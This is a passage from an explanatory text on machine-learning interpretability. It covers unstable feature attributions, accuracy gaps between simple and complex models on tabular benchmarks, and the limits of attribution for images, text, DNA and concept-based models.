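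The survey's models trained each tree on a random 80% of the rows and columns. Without this sampling, the boosting software Caraker and colleagues used produced the same ranking for every seed, but a lender who updates the data can still get a different ranking. On a breast-cancer data set with 435 pairs of columns, random row sampling during training made 67 pairs unstable, and training on different 80% subsets of the data with no sampling during training made 45 unstable.

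### Averaging over 25 models

Since the theorem forces a choice, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models independently and averages each column's global score over them. The analyst then reports two columns as tied if a statistical test shows that their average difference is less than about two standard errors.

In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced disagreements within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. But averaging 25 models is not always enough. The breast-cancer data includes the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei in each sample, which have a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of these two features differed between single models 45% of the time, and between averages of 25 models 30% of the time.

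To keep the chance of a wrong order at 5%, the number of models has to be about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two columns' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For perimeter and area, this comes to about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreements with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models for this test. Every average of 50 was therefore apparently the same average.

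A tie means only that 25 models are too few to establish the order of two columns, which may still differ in importance. Perimeter had an average score of 0.940 and area 0.901. With enough models the test would put perimeter first, but the difference would still be too small to matter.

### What a lender or auditor can conclude

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income columns, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason would have depended on which model the lender used. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the models and reporting tied columns as joint reasons.

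Averaging explanations across models would be misleading if the lender makes decisions with just one of them. Suppose the lender uses f = x₁, and f = x₂ predicts equally well. The averaged explanation would imply that both columns matter, but an applicant who improved only x₂ would get the same decision again. The interventional Shapley values for the model in use are correctly zero for x₂, and they stay the same as long as the lender keeps that model. But the lender can't infer from them that x₁ is a better sign of default than x₂.

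A lender could instead make decisions with the average of the 25 models. The Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so the average model's values are exactly the averages of the individual models' signed values. The explanation would describe the model in use and change less after retraining, but the lender would have to run 25 models for each application.

Auditors face a similar problem when they look for indirect discrimination. If postcode is a proxy for race and is correlated with income, a SHAP ranking might put postcode third in one model and eighth in another. Caraker and colleagues conclude that such an audit is a coin flip when the two columns are about equally important. This is true when the auditor uses one model to judge the lender's training procedure. An auditor who only wants to know how the columns rank in the current model can repeat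 the calculation and get the same answer.

A low rank for postcode does not rule out that the model uses information about race, because income or other columns may carry the same information. An interventional Shapley value of zero for race shows only that the model does not take race as an input. Observational Shapley values can show whether its predictions are associated with race through other columns, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can too.

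Conclusions about a whole group of correlated columns are usually safer than conclusions about a single column. The perfect models of two identical columns divided the credit differently but gave the same total. However, the lender has to add the Shapley values before taking absolute values. For an applicant one unit above average, the signed values add up to 2 whether the coefficients are 1 and 1 or 5 and −3, but the absolute values add up to 2 in the first case and 8 in the second.

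## How much accuracy simple models give up as data gets richer

People use importance scores and Shapley values mainly when they can't read the model directly. A lender could choose a model simple enough to read, but its predictions might be worse.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that on structured data with meaningful columns, simple models such as logistic regression are often about as accurate as complex ones such as boosted trees and neural networks. Her claim is about data after preprocessing, so analysts can improve the columns first. This seems to conflict with Lipton's complaint that, to match neural networks, linear models often need columns too heavily engineered to understand.

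Rudin and Lipton may both be right, because Rudin was writing about tables whose columns already have meanings, while Lipton's example came from hourly hospital records.

### Earlier comparisons

*Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) compared models on 30 public tabular data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. These are the AUCs of three models on six of those data sets. The support vector machine is a complex model that can capture interactions between columns.

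| Data set | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Spam | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mozilla4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MONK's problem 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Logistic regression did about as well as the other models on the first three data sets and much worse on the electricity data. Gosiewska and Biecek class boosted trees as complex, but each of their trees had only one split, so together the trees form an additive model. This model beat the support vector machine on the electricity data, so logistic regression probably did badly there because it fits straight lines, not because it lacks interactions. MONK's problem 1 is an artificial puzzle whose answer depends partly on whether two columns match. Logistic regression and the boosted trees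 couldn't solve it because both add up separate effects.

Gosiewska and Biecek also tried to improve the columns automatically by cutting each numerical column into bands wherever a complex model's average prediction changed. They then fitted a logistic regression to the bands. When the bands came from boosted trees, the regression's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on the electricity data but fell from 0.96 to 0.77 on another data set, called scene.

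### Where tables stand now

One-off comparisons like this go out of date, so Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) created *TabArena*, a benchmark that they keep adding models to. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They removed duplicates, data with quality problems, and tables made from images or other material for which specialised methods might work better.

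When TabArena opened, boosted trees were still among the strongest models. Neural networks pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables now lead. One of them, TabPFN, takes the training rows of a new table with their outcomes and predicts the outcome of a new case without changing any of its parameters. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' technical report for the September version, the model has 220 million parameters, far too many for anyone to read.

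TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one. A second measure, improvability, reflects the size of the gap by taking the percentage by which the best model's error on a table is lower than the given model's, averaged over all tables. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If a model has an AUC of 0.80 and the best model has 0.85, their errors are 0.20 and 0.15. The best model's error is 25% lower, so the first model's improvability on that table is 25%.

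*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the standings of 99 entries at the end of October. To make the gaps easier to picture, the table below also converts each average improvability into an AUC on a hypothetical dataset where the best model reaches 0.85, and into an error on a scale where the best model's error is 100.

| Model | Elo | Improvability, categories | As an AUC (best = 0.85) | Improvability, numbers | As an error (best = 100) |
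|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 32% | 0.779 | 39% | 163 |
| Additive model (EBM) | 1,254 | 22% | 0.808 | 16% | 120 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 25% | 0.800 | 16% | 119 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 1,400 | 19% | 0.815 | 10% | 111 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 9% | 0.835 | 3% | 103 |

TabPFN-3.5 ran with its default settings, while the other four entries were tuned. Two newer networks trained on tables, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had slightly higher ratings of 1,957 and 1,948, although the margins of error overlap.

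Linear models gave up a lot of accuracy, especially when predicting numbers. The additive model did much better and roughly matched the random forest, so people who use a forest and then try to interpret its importance scores may often be giving up readability without gaining accuracy. CatBoost's Elo rating implies that it beats the additive model about 70% of the time, but the typical gap is less than 0.01 in AUC and about 7% in error when predicting numbers. If "simple" includes additive models, Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the forests and boosted trees that were the main competition in 2019. The claim holds up less well against TabPFN-3.5, where the gap is about 0.03 in AUC and 16% in error when predicting numbers.

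These results make the simple models look slightly more accurate than they are. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) normally includes effects for some pairs of columns as well as its single-column curves. Each tuned entry is also an average of many fitted models. An average of linear regressions is still a linear regression, but averaging the probabilities from several logistic regressions does not generally give a logistic regression. With default settings, EBM's improvability on categories was 24%, compared with 22% for the tuned entry. None of the 99 entries is a single decision tree, so the benchmark provides no evidence about small trees.

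*TabArena* splits its tables at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a harder collection of 142 tables. Some of its tests use cases from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, or from a later period. In June, tuned conventional models still outperformed table-trained networks on very large tables and on grouped data. By September, according to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 led overall, but tuned conventional neural networks remained ahead on large, grouped and later-period data.

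Cheng and colleagues report improvability of 31% for linear models, 28% for forests, 21% for CatBoost and 13% for TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena's classification tables. The choice of columns also mattered, as TabPFN-3.5 rose from sixth place to first on grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows when Prior Labs added each row's group to its input.

Both benchmarks test only part of Rudin's claim, because nobody redesigned the columns to suit the linear model. Better columns might close the accuracy gap, or they might improve the complex models just as much.

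### Diagnosing children in intensive care

In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) redesigned the columns. They used records of 10,401 stays of at least 12 hours in the children's intensive-care unit at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, with 13 measured variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood glucose. The task was to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had, with an average of just over two per child.

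The researchers averaged the measurements within each hour. Staff usually recorded heart rate about once an hour but tested blood glucose only about once a day, so most hourly glucose values were missing. Stays also varied in length. A recurrent network can handle this because it processes one hour at a time, but logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every child. Its "raw" version therefore received 12 hours each from the beginning, middle and end of the stay, with markers for missing values, for a total of 936 inputs.

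For the hand-engineered version, they calculated 12 summaries of each variable:

- the first and last values and the difference between them
- the minimum and maximum
- the mean, standard deviation, median, and 25th and 75th percentiles
- the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted through the values

Eight more columns described when staff had measured the variable. The researchers calculated all 20 for each of the 13 variables, over the whole stay and over its beginning, middle and end, which gave 20 × 13 × 4 = 1,040 columns.

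They also trained an ordinary feed-forward neural network on both versions. These were the best results for each combination:

| Model | Input | Micro AUC | Macro AUC | Correct diagnoses in ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each diagnosis | None | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | Hourly values | 0.824 | 0.744 | 1.05 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 columns | 0.847 | 0.775 | 1.17 |
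| Feed-forward network | Hourly values | 0.842 | 0.781 | 1.08 |
| Feed-forward network | 1,040 columns | 0.867 | 0.816 | 1.20 |
| Recurrent network | Full series | 0.873 | 0.825 | 1.22 |

Micro AUC is computed by ranking all pairs of child and diagnosis together. Ranking them only by how common each diagnosis is would already score 0.713, since common diagnoses are more often correct. Macro AUC is the average of the separate AUCs for each diagnosis, so the same ranking would score 0.5. The highest possible score in the last column is 2.28, because most children had fewer than ten diagnoses.

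The hand-engineered columns closed about half the gap in micro AUC between logistic regression and the recurrent network (0.023 out of 0.049). The remaining difference amounts to roughly one more correct suggestion for every 20 children.

Most of that difference apparently arose because logistic regression simply adds up the summary columns, rather than because the columns left out information the recurrent network used. The feed-forward network, which used the same 1,040 columns as logistic regression, scored 0.020 higher than it and only 0.006 lower than the recurrent network. This split is approximate because the two networks differ in other ways. Lipton and colleagues also tested every model on the same tenth of the stays and gave no margins of error for these scores, so a difference of 0.006 could be due to chance.

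The columns improved the feed-forward network about as much as they improved logistic regression. The gap between the two models was 0.018 with the hourly values and 0.020 with the columns. Better preprocessing made the simple model more accurate here but did not narrow the gap with a complex model that used the same columns.

### What a missing measurement means

Some of the columns made up for a specific weakness of linear models. Suppose the software replaces a missing value x with 0 and sets a marker m to 1. The model then adds

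w × 0 + θ × 1 = θ

where w is the coefficient of the measurement and θ is the coefficient of the marker. Filling the gap with the value θ/w would have had exactly the same effect, since w × θ/w = θ. The marker therefore only lets the model choose one substitute value for each input and use it for every child. A recurrent network can treat the same gap differently depending on what came before it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that one child's heart rate might be missing because the child went for a walk and another's because of an emergency.

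Summaries of the gaps give a linear model more to work with. One column was the share of hours in which staff measured a variable, which tends to reflect how worried they were. Another was the standard deviation of the sequence of markers. If staff measured the variable in a share p of the hours, this equals

√(p(1 − p))

This column adds no information beyond p, but it is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A linear model can therefore use it to treat occasional measurement differently from both constant measurement and none. The column is designed to improve accuracy, and few doctors would ask for it.

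Adding the columns about measurement raised logistic regression's micro AUC from 0.840 to 0.847. With those columns alone, and none of the measurements themselves, it still reached 0.819. The models therefore partly learned how staff behave, and that behavior could change if staff started relying on the predictions.

### Why 1,040 columns are hard to read

Most of these columns are easy to understand one at a time. A doctor knows what the highest heart rate in the first 12 hours means and why it might matter. Lipton's objection to heavily engineered columns applies to this model mainly because of how many columns there are and how much they overlap.

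Heart rate alone accounts for 80 columns. The difference between the last and first values is an exact linear combination of two other columns, so only the researchers' ridge penalty determines how the model divides weight among the three. For a stay of exactly 12 hours, the beginning, middle, end and whole stay are the same period, so every summary appears four times. A reader who wants to know what happens when only the mean heart rate rises would have to hold the median, the percentiles and the other windows' means constant.

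The linear model also has a separate set of coefficients for each diagnosis, 133,120 in total. Judging by its layer sizes, the recurrent network has about 227,000 parameters, so the linear model is not much smaller.

Adding up the contributions of all 80 heart-rate columns, and doing the same for each other variable, would give a more useful explanation. A doctor could then see 13 numbers for a diagnosis, one for each measured variable. From these, the doctor could tell that heart rate raised the predicted risk, but not whether this was due to a high peak, a rising trend or frequent measurement.

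Lipton and colleagues did not test a shorter list of columns, which might be readable and still work well, so their study leaves open how much accuracy a linear model must lose to become readable. It shows that a linear model can use mostly understandable columns and still perform worse than a neural network and be too large for a person to follow.

### Patterns that nobody planned for

A fixed summary keeps the patterns its designer expected to matter. Suppose two children each stay for 12 hours, with a heart rate of either 100 or 140 beats per minute in each hour. Child A's heart rate is 140 in hours 5 to 8, and Child B's is 140 in hours 2, 5, 8 and 11.

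Both children have the same first and last values, minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and percentiles. The hours with a fast heart rate also have the same average position in time, so the fitted line is flat at 113.3 for both. If staff measured heart rate every hour, all 80 heart-rate columns are identical. No model can use these columns to distinguish one four-hour episode from four brief ones.

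The recurrent network in the study could in principle keep this difference. Each of its memory cells stores a number and updates it every hour:

new memory = input gate × new information + forget gate × old memory

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the latest measurements and its previous state. For example, a cell could add 1 for every hour with a fast heart rate and reset to 0 after a normal hour. It would reach 4 for child A and never exceed 1 for child B. If this rule helps predict the diagnoses, the network can learn it during training without anyone programming it. With only about 8,300 training stays, however, the network may also miss useful patterns or learn accidental ones.

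A designer who thought of this difference could add a column for the longest run of fast hours. Doing the same for every variable and window would add 52 columns. Patterns that involve several variables are harder to cover. Each of the 1,040 columns summarises one variable, so none records whether a child's heart sped up before or after their blood pressure fell.

The recurrent network did only slightly better than the feed-forward one, which suggests that such patterns added little in this study or that the network failed to find them. Current models might produce different gaps on the same records. More recently, Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3.5 on 100 time-series forecasting tasks, turning each series into a table of calendar and seasonal columns. It came sixth of 29 methods, behind five models built specifically for time series. As in the hospital study, a powerful model with hand-engineered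 columns came close to the best without matching it.

### Benchmark gaps and a particular problem

The accuracy gap between simple and complex models can vary widely between data sets, so a lender can't predict the gap on its own data from the average alone. In the 2020 comparison, replacing logistic regression with boosted trees raised the AUC by 0.17 on the electricity data and lowered it by 0.01 on the credit data.

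In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) show how much such averages depend on consistency. When they added an imaginary model to TabArena that always came sixth, it took first place in the Elo ranking. Another imaginary model, which came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, stayed outside the top ten on four of the five leaderboard measures. Nine of the 27 real models were statistically unmatched on at least one data set, including CatBoost, which fell well behind on many others.

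Improvability can exaggerate differences on problems that models have nearly solved. Raising AUC from 0.998 to 0.999 halves the error, as does raising it from 0.80 to 0.90. Prior Labs found that two data sets with AUCs above 0.997 accounted for most of the difference in improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and a close rival.

Improvability also changes as new models arrive. On numerical outcomes, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported an improvability of 1.6% for that model in May. By the end of October, it had risen to 4.9%, while the model's Elo rating had barely changed. A linear model's improvability can also rise without its predictions getting worse.

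A lender can measure the gap by fitting an additive model and a complex one to its past loans and testing both on later applicants. Testing on later applicants matters because simple models sometimes lose less accuracy on unfamiliar cases, as Muckley and colleagues found with their one-column regressions. The test also needs enough defaults. With 100 defaults among 1,000 applicants, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.027, as large as the typical gap between the additive model and TabPFN-3.5 in the table above. Comparing both models on the same applicants reduces the uncertainty, since cases that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, but a small lender might still be unable to tell whether the complex model was better.

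## Why attribution weakens for images, text and sequences

A lender's data already has columns such as debt ratio and late payments. An analyst could also put photographs into a table, with one row per photograph and one column per pixel. Software can calculate coefficients, importance scores and Shapley values the same way for both tables, but people learn much less from the results for pixels.

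### Shifting a photograph by one pixel

The late-payments column means the same thing for every applicant. The column for the pixel in row 40, position 25 always records the brightness at that spot, but the spot has no constant relationship to the scene. It may show part of a cat's ear in one photograph and a patch of sky in the next.

If every value in the loan table moves one column to the right, applicant B's debt ratio of 0.65 lands in the late-payments column and the row becomes nonsense. The same shift in the photograph changes nearly every pixel's value, but a viewer still sees the same cat.

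Most of these changes are small, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If brightness has a standard deviation of σ and neighbours have a correlation of ρ, the average squared change is

2(1 − ρ)σ²

If neighboring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, shifting an image by one pixel changes a typical pixel by about 0.3σ. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further pixel, a ten-pixel shift changes a typical pixel by about 0.9σ. Two unrelated photographs differ by about 1.4σ, so shifting a photograph of a cat by ten pixels changes its pixel values more than half as much as replacing it with an unrelated photograph.

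If a linear model's prediction must stay the same wherever a cat appears in a picture, the model can use only the picture's total brightness, which is not enough to identify the cat. In a black picture with one bright pixel, moving that pixel one place leaves the prediction unchanged only if the old and new positions have equal coefficients. The same argument applies across the whole picture, so all the coefficients must be equal.

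Aligning images first can give each pixel position a rough meaning. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each 784-pixel image contains a digit that has been centred and scaled to a standard size, so a pixel in the middle is often dark for a 0 and bright for an 8. This alignment is a form of feature engineering, and it is harder to do for photographs of cats.

### Too many copies of the same information

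A person who recognises a cat in a 2,000 × 2,000 pixel picture will usually still recognise it at 200 × 200. Each pixel in the smaller picture replaces 100 in the larger one, and those 100 often have nearly the same value.

As with the identical columns earlier, a linear model can put its whole coefficient on one of 100 identical pixels or split it among them. If it splits the coefficient equally, each pixel gets a hundredth of the attribution and a ten-thousandth of the permutation importance that a single pixel would have had. Increasing the image resolution would therefore make each pixel look less important.

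Summing attributions over a patch of pixels avoids some of this. But somebody has to choose the patch boundaries, and a patch at a fixed position covers an ear in one photograph and sky in another.

### Outcomes that depend on arrangement

Inputs with fixed meanings can still suit a decision tree poorly. Poesia and Sampaio (2025) use chess as an example in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*. "The piece on e4" means the same thing in every game, but each square alone contains almost no information about the state of the game. A tree that predicts the winner may miss a queen if it reaches a leaf before checking all 64 squares. A single engineered column, the difference in the total value of the two players' pieces, lets a very shallow tree predict much better than chance.

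A linear model can calculate that difference from the squares because the difference is a sum. With the usual piece values, the model would give a coefficient of 9 to each of the 64 "white queen on this square" columns. But it could not find out whether the queen is under attack by adding up separate squares, because that depends on where several pieces stand in relation to one another.

The problem appears in a small invented example where each picture is a ring of ten pixels, two of them bright. In class A the bright pixels are next to each other, and in class B one dark pixel separates them. Each class has ten possible pictures, one for each starting position, and all 20 are equally common.

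Any given pixel is bright in two of the ten pictures in each class, so a single pixel gives no information about the class. Logistic regression gives all ten pixels a coefficient of zero, and no first question about a single pixel reduces impurity in a decision tree. But an engineered column that counts the bright pixels with a bright pixel immediately to their right separates the classes perfectly with a single question.

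An analyst could instead add a column for every pair of pixels and use a linear model to select among them. The ring has only 45 pairs, but the digit images have 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. The outline of a digit involves far more than three pixels.

Importance scores don't recover the pattern either. If a neural network learns the ring rule and treats all positions alike, permutation importance gives all ten pixels the same score. Shuffling a pixel's values also produces rings with one or three bright pixels, which never occur in the data.

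### A readable formula that gives no reasons

Suppose a logistic regression on the digit images predicts whether a digit is a 4, and its coefficient for the pixel in row 14, position 9 is 2. That pixel's average brightness is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in one image its brightness is 0.8. Its attribution for that image is 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1, so it adds 1 to the log-odds compared with a pixel of average brightness.

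That statement is exact, and anyone can check it. Each of the other 783 pixels has a similar statement, and all 784 together account for the whole prediction. But a person who asks why the image looks like a 4 learns only that certain spots were brighter or darker than usual. Mumuni and Mumuni make the same point about linear models, and add that explanations based on single pixels can change with small variations in brightness that don't affect how the picture looks.

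Software often displays such attributions as a coloured map over the image. The highest values may follow the vertical stroke of the 4, which feels like an explanation, but the idea of a stroke comes from the viewer. The model has no column for strokes, and the same attributions in a list would not suggest one. Astronomers avoid this problem by measuring the width and length of the light before training a model.

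### Words have names but lose their order

Text has the same problem with positions. If the columns are "first word", "second word" and so on, adding "Hello" to the start of a message moves all the original words into different columns. Counting words solves this. The column for "prize" counts how often the word appears anywhere in the message, and adding "Hello" changes only the column for "hello".

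These columns also have names that readers understand. *An Efficient Classification Model for Cyber Text* (2025) uses decision trees to separate spam from ordinary messages, and interprets them by which words or word stems appear near the top. A reader who sees a split on "prize" there can guess why it helps, but couldn't do the same for a split on the brightness of pixel 373.

The guess may still be wrong, because a word's meaning depends on its surroundings. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a lender. "The food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" have identical word counts, so a model that uses only those counts can't tell them apart. Counts discard word order, just as the summaries of the hospital records discarded the order of fast and normal hours. Columns for pairs of adjacent words, such as "not good", restore some of the order, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words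 has 100 million possible pairs.

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) gives some idea of what the loss costs. It introduces CLIPPER, which uses a language model that writes code to learn readable models from examples. One version had access to the raw text and another only to the set of words in each text. These were their error rates on a classification task:

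| Training examples | Raw text | Word sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| 200 | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 750 | 6.9% | 9.0% |

The gap was negligible with 50 examples, when both versions had little to learn from, and grew to about two percentage points with 750. Word order may not explain the whole gap, because a set also leaves out how often each word occurs. An error rate of 9% may be good enough for many purposes, which would make word columns a reasonable compromise.

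### Scrambling DNA in stages

Population geneticists can use either hand-engineered features or raw sequences to infer from a sample of DNA whether a population grew or shrank in the past, or whether natural selection favoured a variant. Traditionally they used summary statistics, which are hand-engineered columns with formulas based on genetic theory. One might measure how common the variants in a region are, and another how strongly nearby variants are associated. Shuffling such a column among test cases makes sense, so permutation importance works as usual.

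Newer methods give a neural network the raw data as a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row is a haplotype, the sequence of variants on one copy of a chromosome, and each column is a position where the sampled copies differ. Each entry records which variant that copy has at that position. The seventh column is the seventh position that varies in that sample, which may be a different place on the chromosome in another sample. Tran, Castellano and Gutenkunst (2025), in *Interpreting Supervised Machine Learning Inferences in Population Genomics Using Haplotype Matrix Permutations*, argue that exchanging rows, columns or whole matrices between test cases would therefore produce no meaningful importance score.

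They scrambled the entries inside each test matrix without retraining the networks, removing known genetic properties in stages. Some matrices contained padding, extra zeros that make every matrix the same size.

| Stage | Change to each matrix | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shuffle the order of the columns | Where the variants lie along the chromosome |
| 2 | Also shuffle the entries within each column | Which variants occur together on the same copy |
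| 3 | Shuffle all the entries | How common the variant at each position is |
| 4 | Gather all the ones together but keep the padding | The remaining variation in how common variants are |
| 5 | Gather the ones so that other zeros merge with the padding | How many variable positions the sample had |

Stage 2 shows why the order of the stages is useful. If three of ten copies have a variant, three still have it after the shuffle, but they are no longer the same three that have the neighboring variant. If a network gets worse at this stage, it probably relied on combinations of variants and not just on how common each one is.

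Tran and colleagues tried this on three published networks. One of them, ImaGene, classifies a region as neutral, under moderate selection or under strong selection. Stage 1 made no difference to it, but after stage 2 it classified every region as neutral. This agrees with genetic theory, because a variant that spreads quickly under selection carries neighbouring variants along, leaving many similar copies of the region. An earlier study had found that a single summary statistic based on such combinations performs about as well as ImaGene.

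The second network estimates three past population sizes and the times of two changes in size. Stages 1 and 2 had little effect on its estimates, but the shuffle at stage 3, which disrupted how common each variant was, made them substantially worse. The pattern held for all five quantities in ten separately trained copies of the network. Merging the padding with the data further worsened some estimates. The network had apparently learned to use the padding, which researchers had added only to make the matrices the same size.

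The third network, disc-pg-gan, distinguishes neutral regions from selected ones. Its AUC did not change until the last and most drastic scrambling, when it fell only slightly. By then, nearly every position in a matrix had the same variant in all the copies, which removes almost everything a geneticist would look for.

None of the stages changes the total number of ones. In the simulated test data, selected regions often had far fewer ones than neutral regions, so a network could do well only by counting them. Tran and colleagues conclude that the training simulations were probably so easy that the network didn't need to learn anything more complex. This would not have been clear from a high AUC alone, and real DNA might be harder to classify by counting ones.

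The method shares some weaknesses with ordinary permutation importance. The scrambled matrices are unlike anything the networks trained on, so the networks have to extrapolate. When all the ones were grouped together, ImaGene switched from classifying every region as neutral to classifying every region as strongly selected, probably because the rows had become so similar. Because ImaGene had failed completely at stage 2, the later stages could not show whether it also used how common the variants were.

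Geneticists could design the stages only because they could already name the properties they wanted to destroy, so the knowledge that normally goes into hand-engineered columns went into the tests instead. If a network had learned to use a new property, the test might show that some stage damaged performance, but it would not identify the property.

### Asking a network to fill in the columns

Another response is to build named columns from the raw record with a neural network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people chose, then predicts the outcome from them. To identify birds, for example, people label the training photographs for concepts such as "red head" and "hooked beak". A network learns to estimate these concepts from the pixels, and a second model, which can be linear, predicts the species from the estimates. The system again has the form g(φ(r)), but φ is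 now a trained network instead of a written rule.

This approach lets a reader inspect the coefficient for "hooked beak", and a user who sees that the network missed a red head can correct that estimate and get a new prediction. Both uses assume that each estimate reflects only the concept it is named after, which often isn't true.

Suppose two species both have red heads, and the network gives a score of 0.91 to every photograph of species A and 0.93 to every photograph of species B, perhaps because B's red is a little brighter. Both scores are correct, since both birds have red heads. But the second model can use the difference:

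log-odds of species B = −276 + 300 × red-head score

The model gives a bird of species A a 5% chance of being species B, and a bird of species B a 95% chance. The attribution credits "red head", a feature that both species share. If a user confirms that the head is red and changes that feature's score to 1, the log-odds of B rise to 24, and the model is practically certain that the bird is a B, whichever species it is.

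Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one type, task leakage, by comparing how much the predicted concept Ĉ and its true value C tell us about the outcome Y:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

If the two species are equally common, the true value contains no information about which species a bird is, while the score contains one bit, which is enough to identify the species. The paper also describes leakage between concepts, where the score for "red head" reveals something about the beak that the true label would not. Some designs add a bypass that sends information from the photograph to the final prediction without going through the named concepts.

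High accuracy on the concepts does not rule out leakage, so researchers have tried to measure it directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes separate scores for leakage about the outcome and leakage between concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tests another measure, mainly on controlled synthetic data. This measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier was used to estimate the information. Finding no leakage with one classifier may therefore mean only that the classifier couldn't detect it.

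A simple remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way of limiting the information that passes through. In the bird example, both species then get a 1 for "red head", and the model can't distinguish them unless another concept separates them. Accuracy falls, but the drop shows that the list of concepts was incomplete, and somebody can add "bright red head". Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a list of numbers to preserve accuracy. Parisini and colleagues find that these models leak information about the outcome by design, and about other concepts too.

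An applicant's debts and income fully determine the debt ratio, so training cannot adjust its second decimal place to encode other information, as it can with a concept score. A hand-engineered column can still reflect several causes, as the telescope's size column does, but a reader can find them by studying the rule. This is harder with a concept score, because the reader has only its name and the network that computes it.

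### Columns written by language models

Language models can write rules without a person having to think of each one. In Poesia and Sampaio's approach, a language model writes short programs that each turn a chess position, image or text into one number. Ordinary trees or forests then use these numbers as columns.

They tried two ways of generating the programs. In the first, they repeatedly train a random forest on all the columns so far, score each column's importance, and show the language model some of the columns with their scores so it can propose better ones. In the second, they grow a single tree and pause at the leaf that accounts for the most error. The language model receives the path of questions leading to that leaf, usually with some of the cases that end up there, and writes new columns to separate them. The tree then uses whichever question works best.

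The resulting models were often about as accurate as neural networks at evaluating chess positions, recognising digits and clothing, and distinguishing human writing from AI writing. Poesia and Sampaio found many of the columns intuitive. Readers can also inspect the code, which is an advantage over a concept score. But one chess model contained up to 50,000 lines of code. Reading that many lines once, at five seconds each, would take about 70 hours, not including time spent on the trees.

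Any bias in the importance scores also affects the first method. Poesia and Sampaio give impurity importance as an example of such a score. It favours columns with many possible cut-offs, so the language model may learn to write finely graded columns even when a yes-or-no question would be easier to understand.

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, set a much tighter limit. Their software looks for biological hypotheses in DNA and RNA, and reduces each model to its ten most important columns. It compares three types of column:

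| Type | Example | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The letter at a given place | Short patterns near a known site |
| Pattern | How often a particular six-letter sequence occurs | Short patterns that recur |
| Program | Whether two patterns occur within a set distance | Properties of the whole sequence |

Position columns can work for sequences because researchers often line them up on a landmark, such as a site where a mutation may occur. "Three letters after the site" then means the same thing in every sequence, unlike "row 40, position 25" in a collection of photographs.

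Saveliev and colleagues studied a chemical mark on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, in mouse cells. Copying the DNA halves the mark, and the cells then restore it. Using 5,789 segments, they predicted from 200 letters of DNA sequence whether the mark would return early or late. A decision tree with features written by a language model reached an AUC of 0.839 on segments from regions it had not trained on. No single position in the sequence predicted the timing on its own. Boosted trees, included as a less readable comparison, did not do meaningfully better on this problem or on the other three they studied.

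The software then tests whether each column would be selected again using random subsets of the data, whether it is related to the outcome by itself, and whether the model loses accuracy without it. These checks can expose columns that were selected by chance, which is important when a language model can propose hundreds of candidates.

Correlation limits the third check, since two programs that measure roughly the same property can both look unnecessary. A column that matters only in combination with another, like the pixels in the ring, can fail the second check.

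None of the three checks establishes that a column matches its description. A program labelled "distance between motifs" might return zero when one motif is missing, and a tree could then use it mainly to detect missing motifs. Somebody could find such a mistake in the code, but only by reading it, just as somebody had to read the formulas behind the telescope's "RMS" columns. Saveliev and colleagues also looked for independent evidence for new columns where they could, which is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the same data.

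### Looking for readable units inside a network

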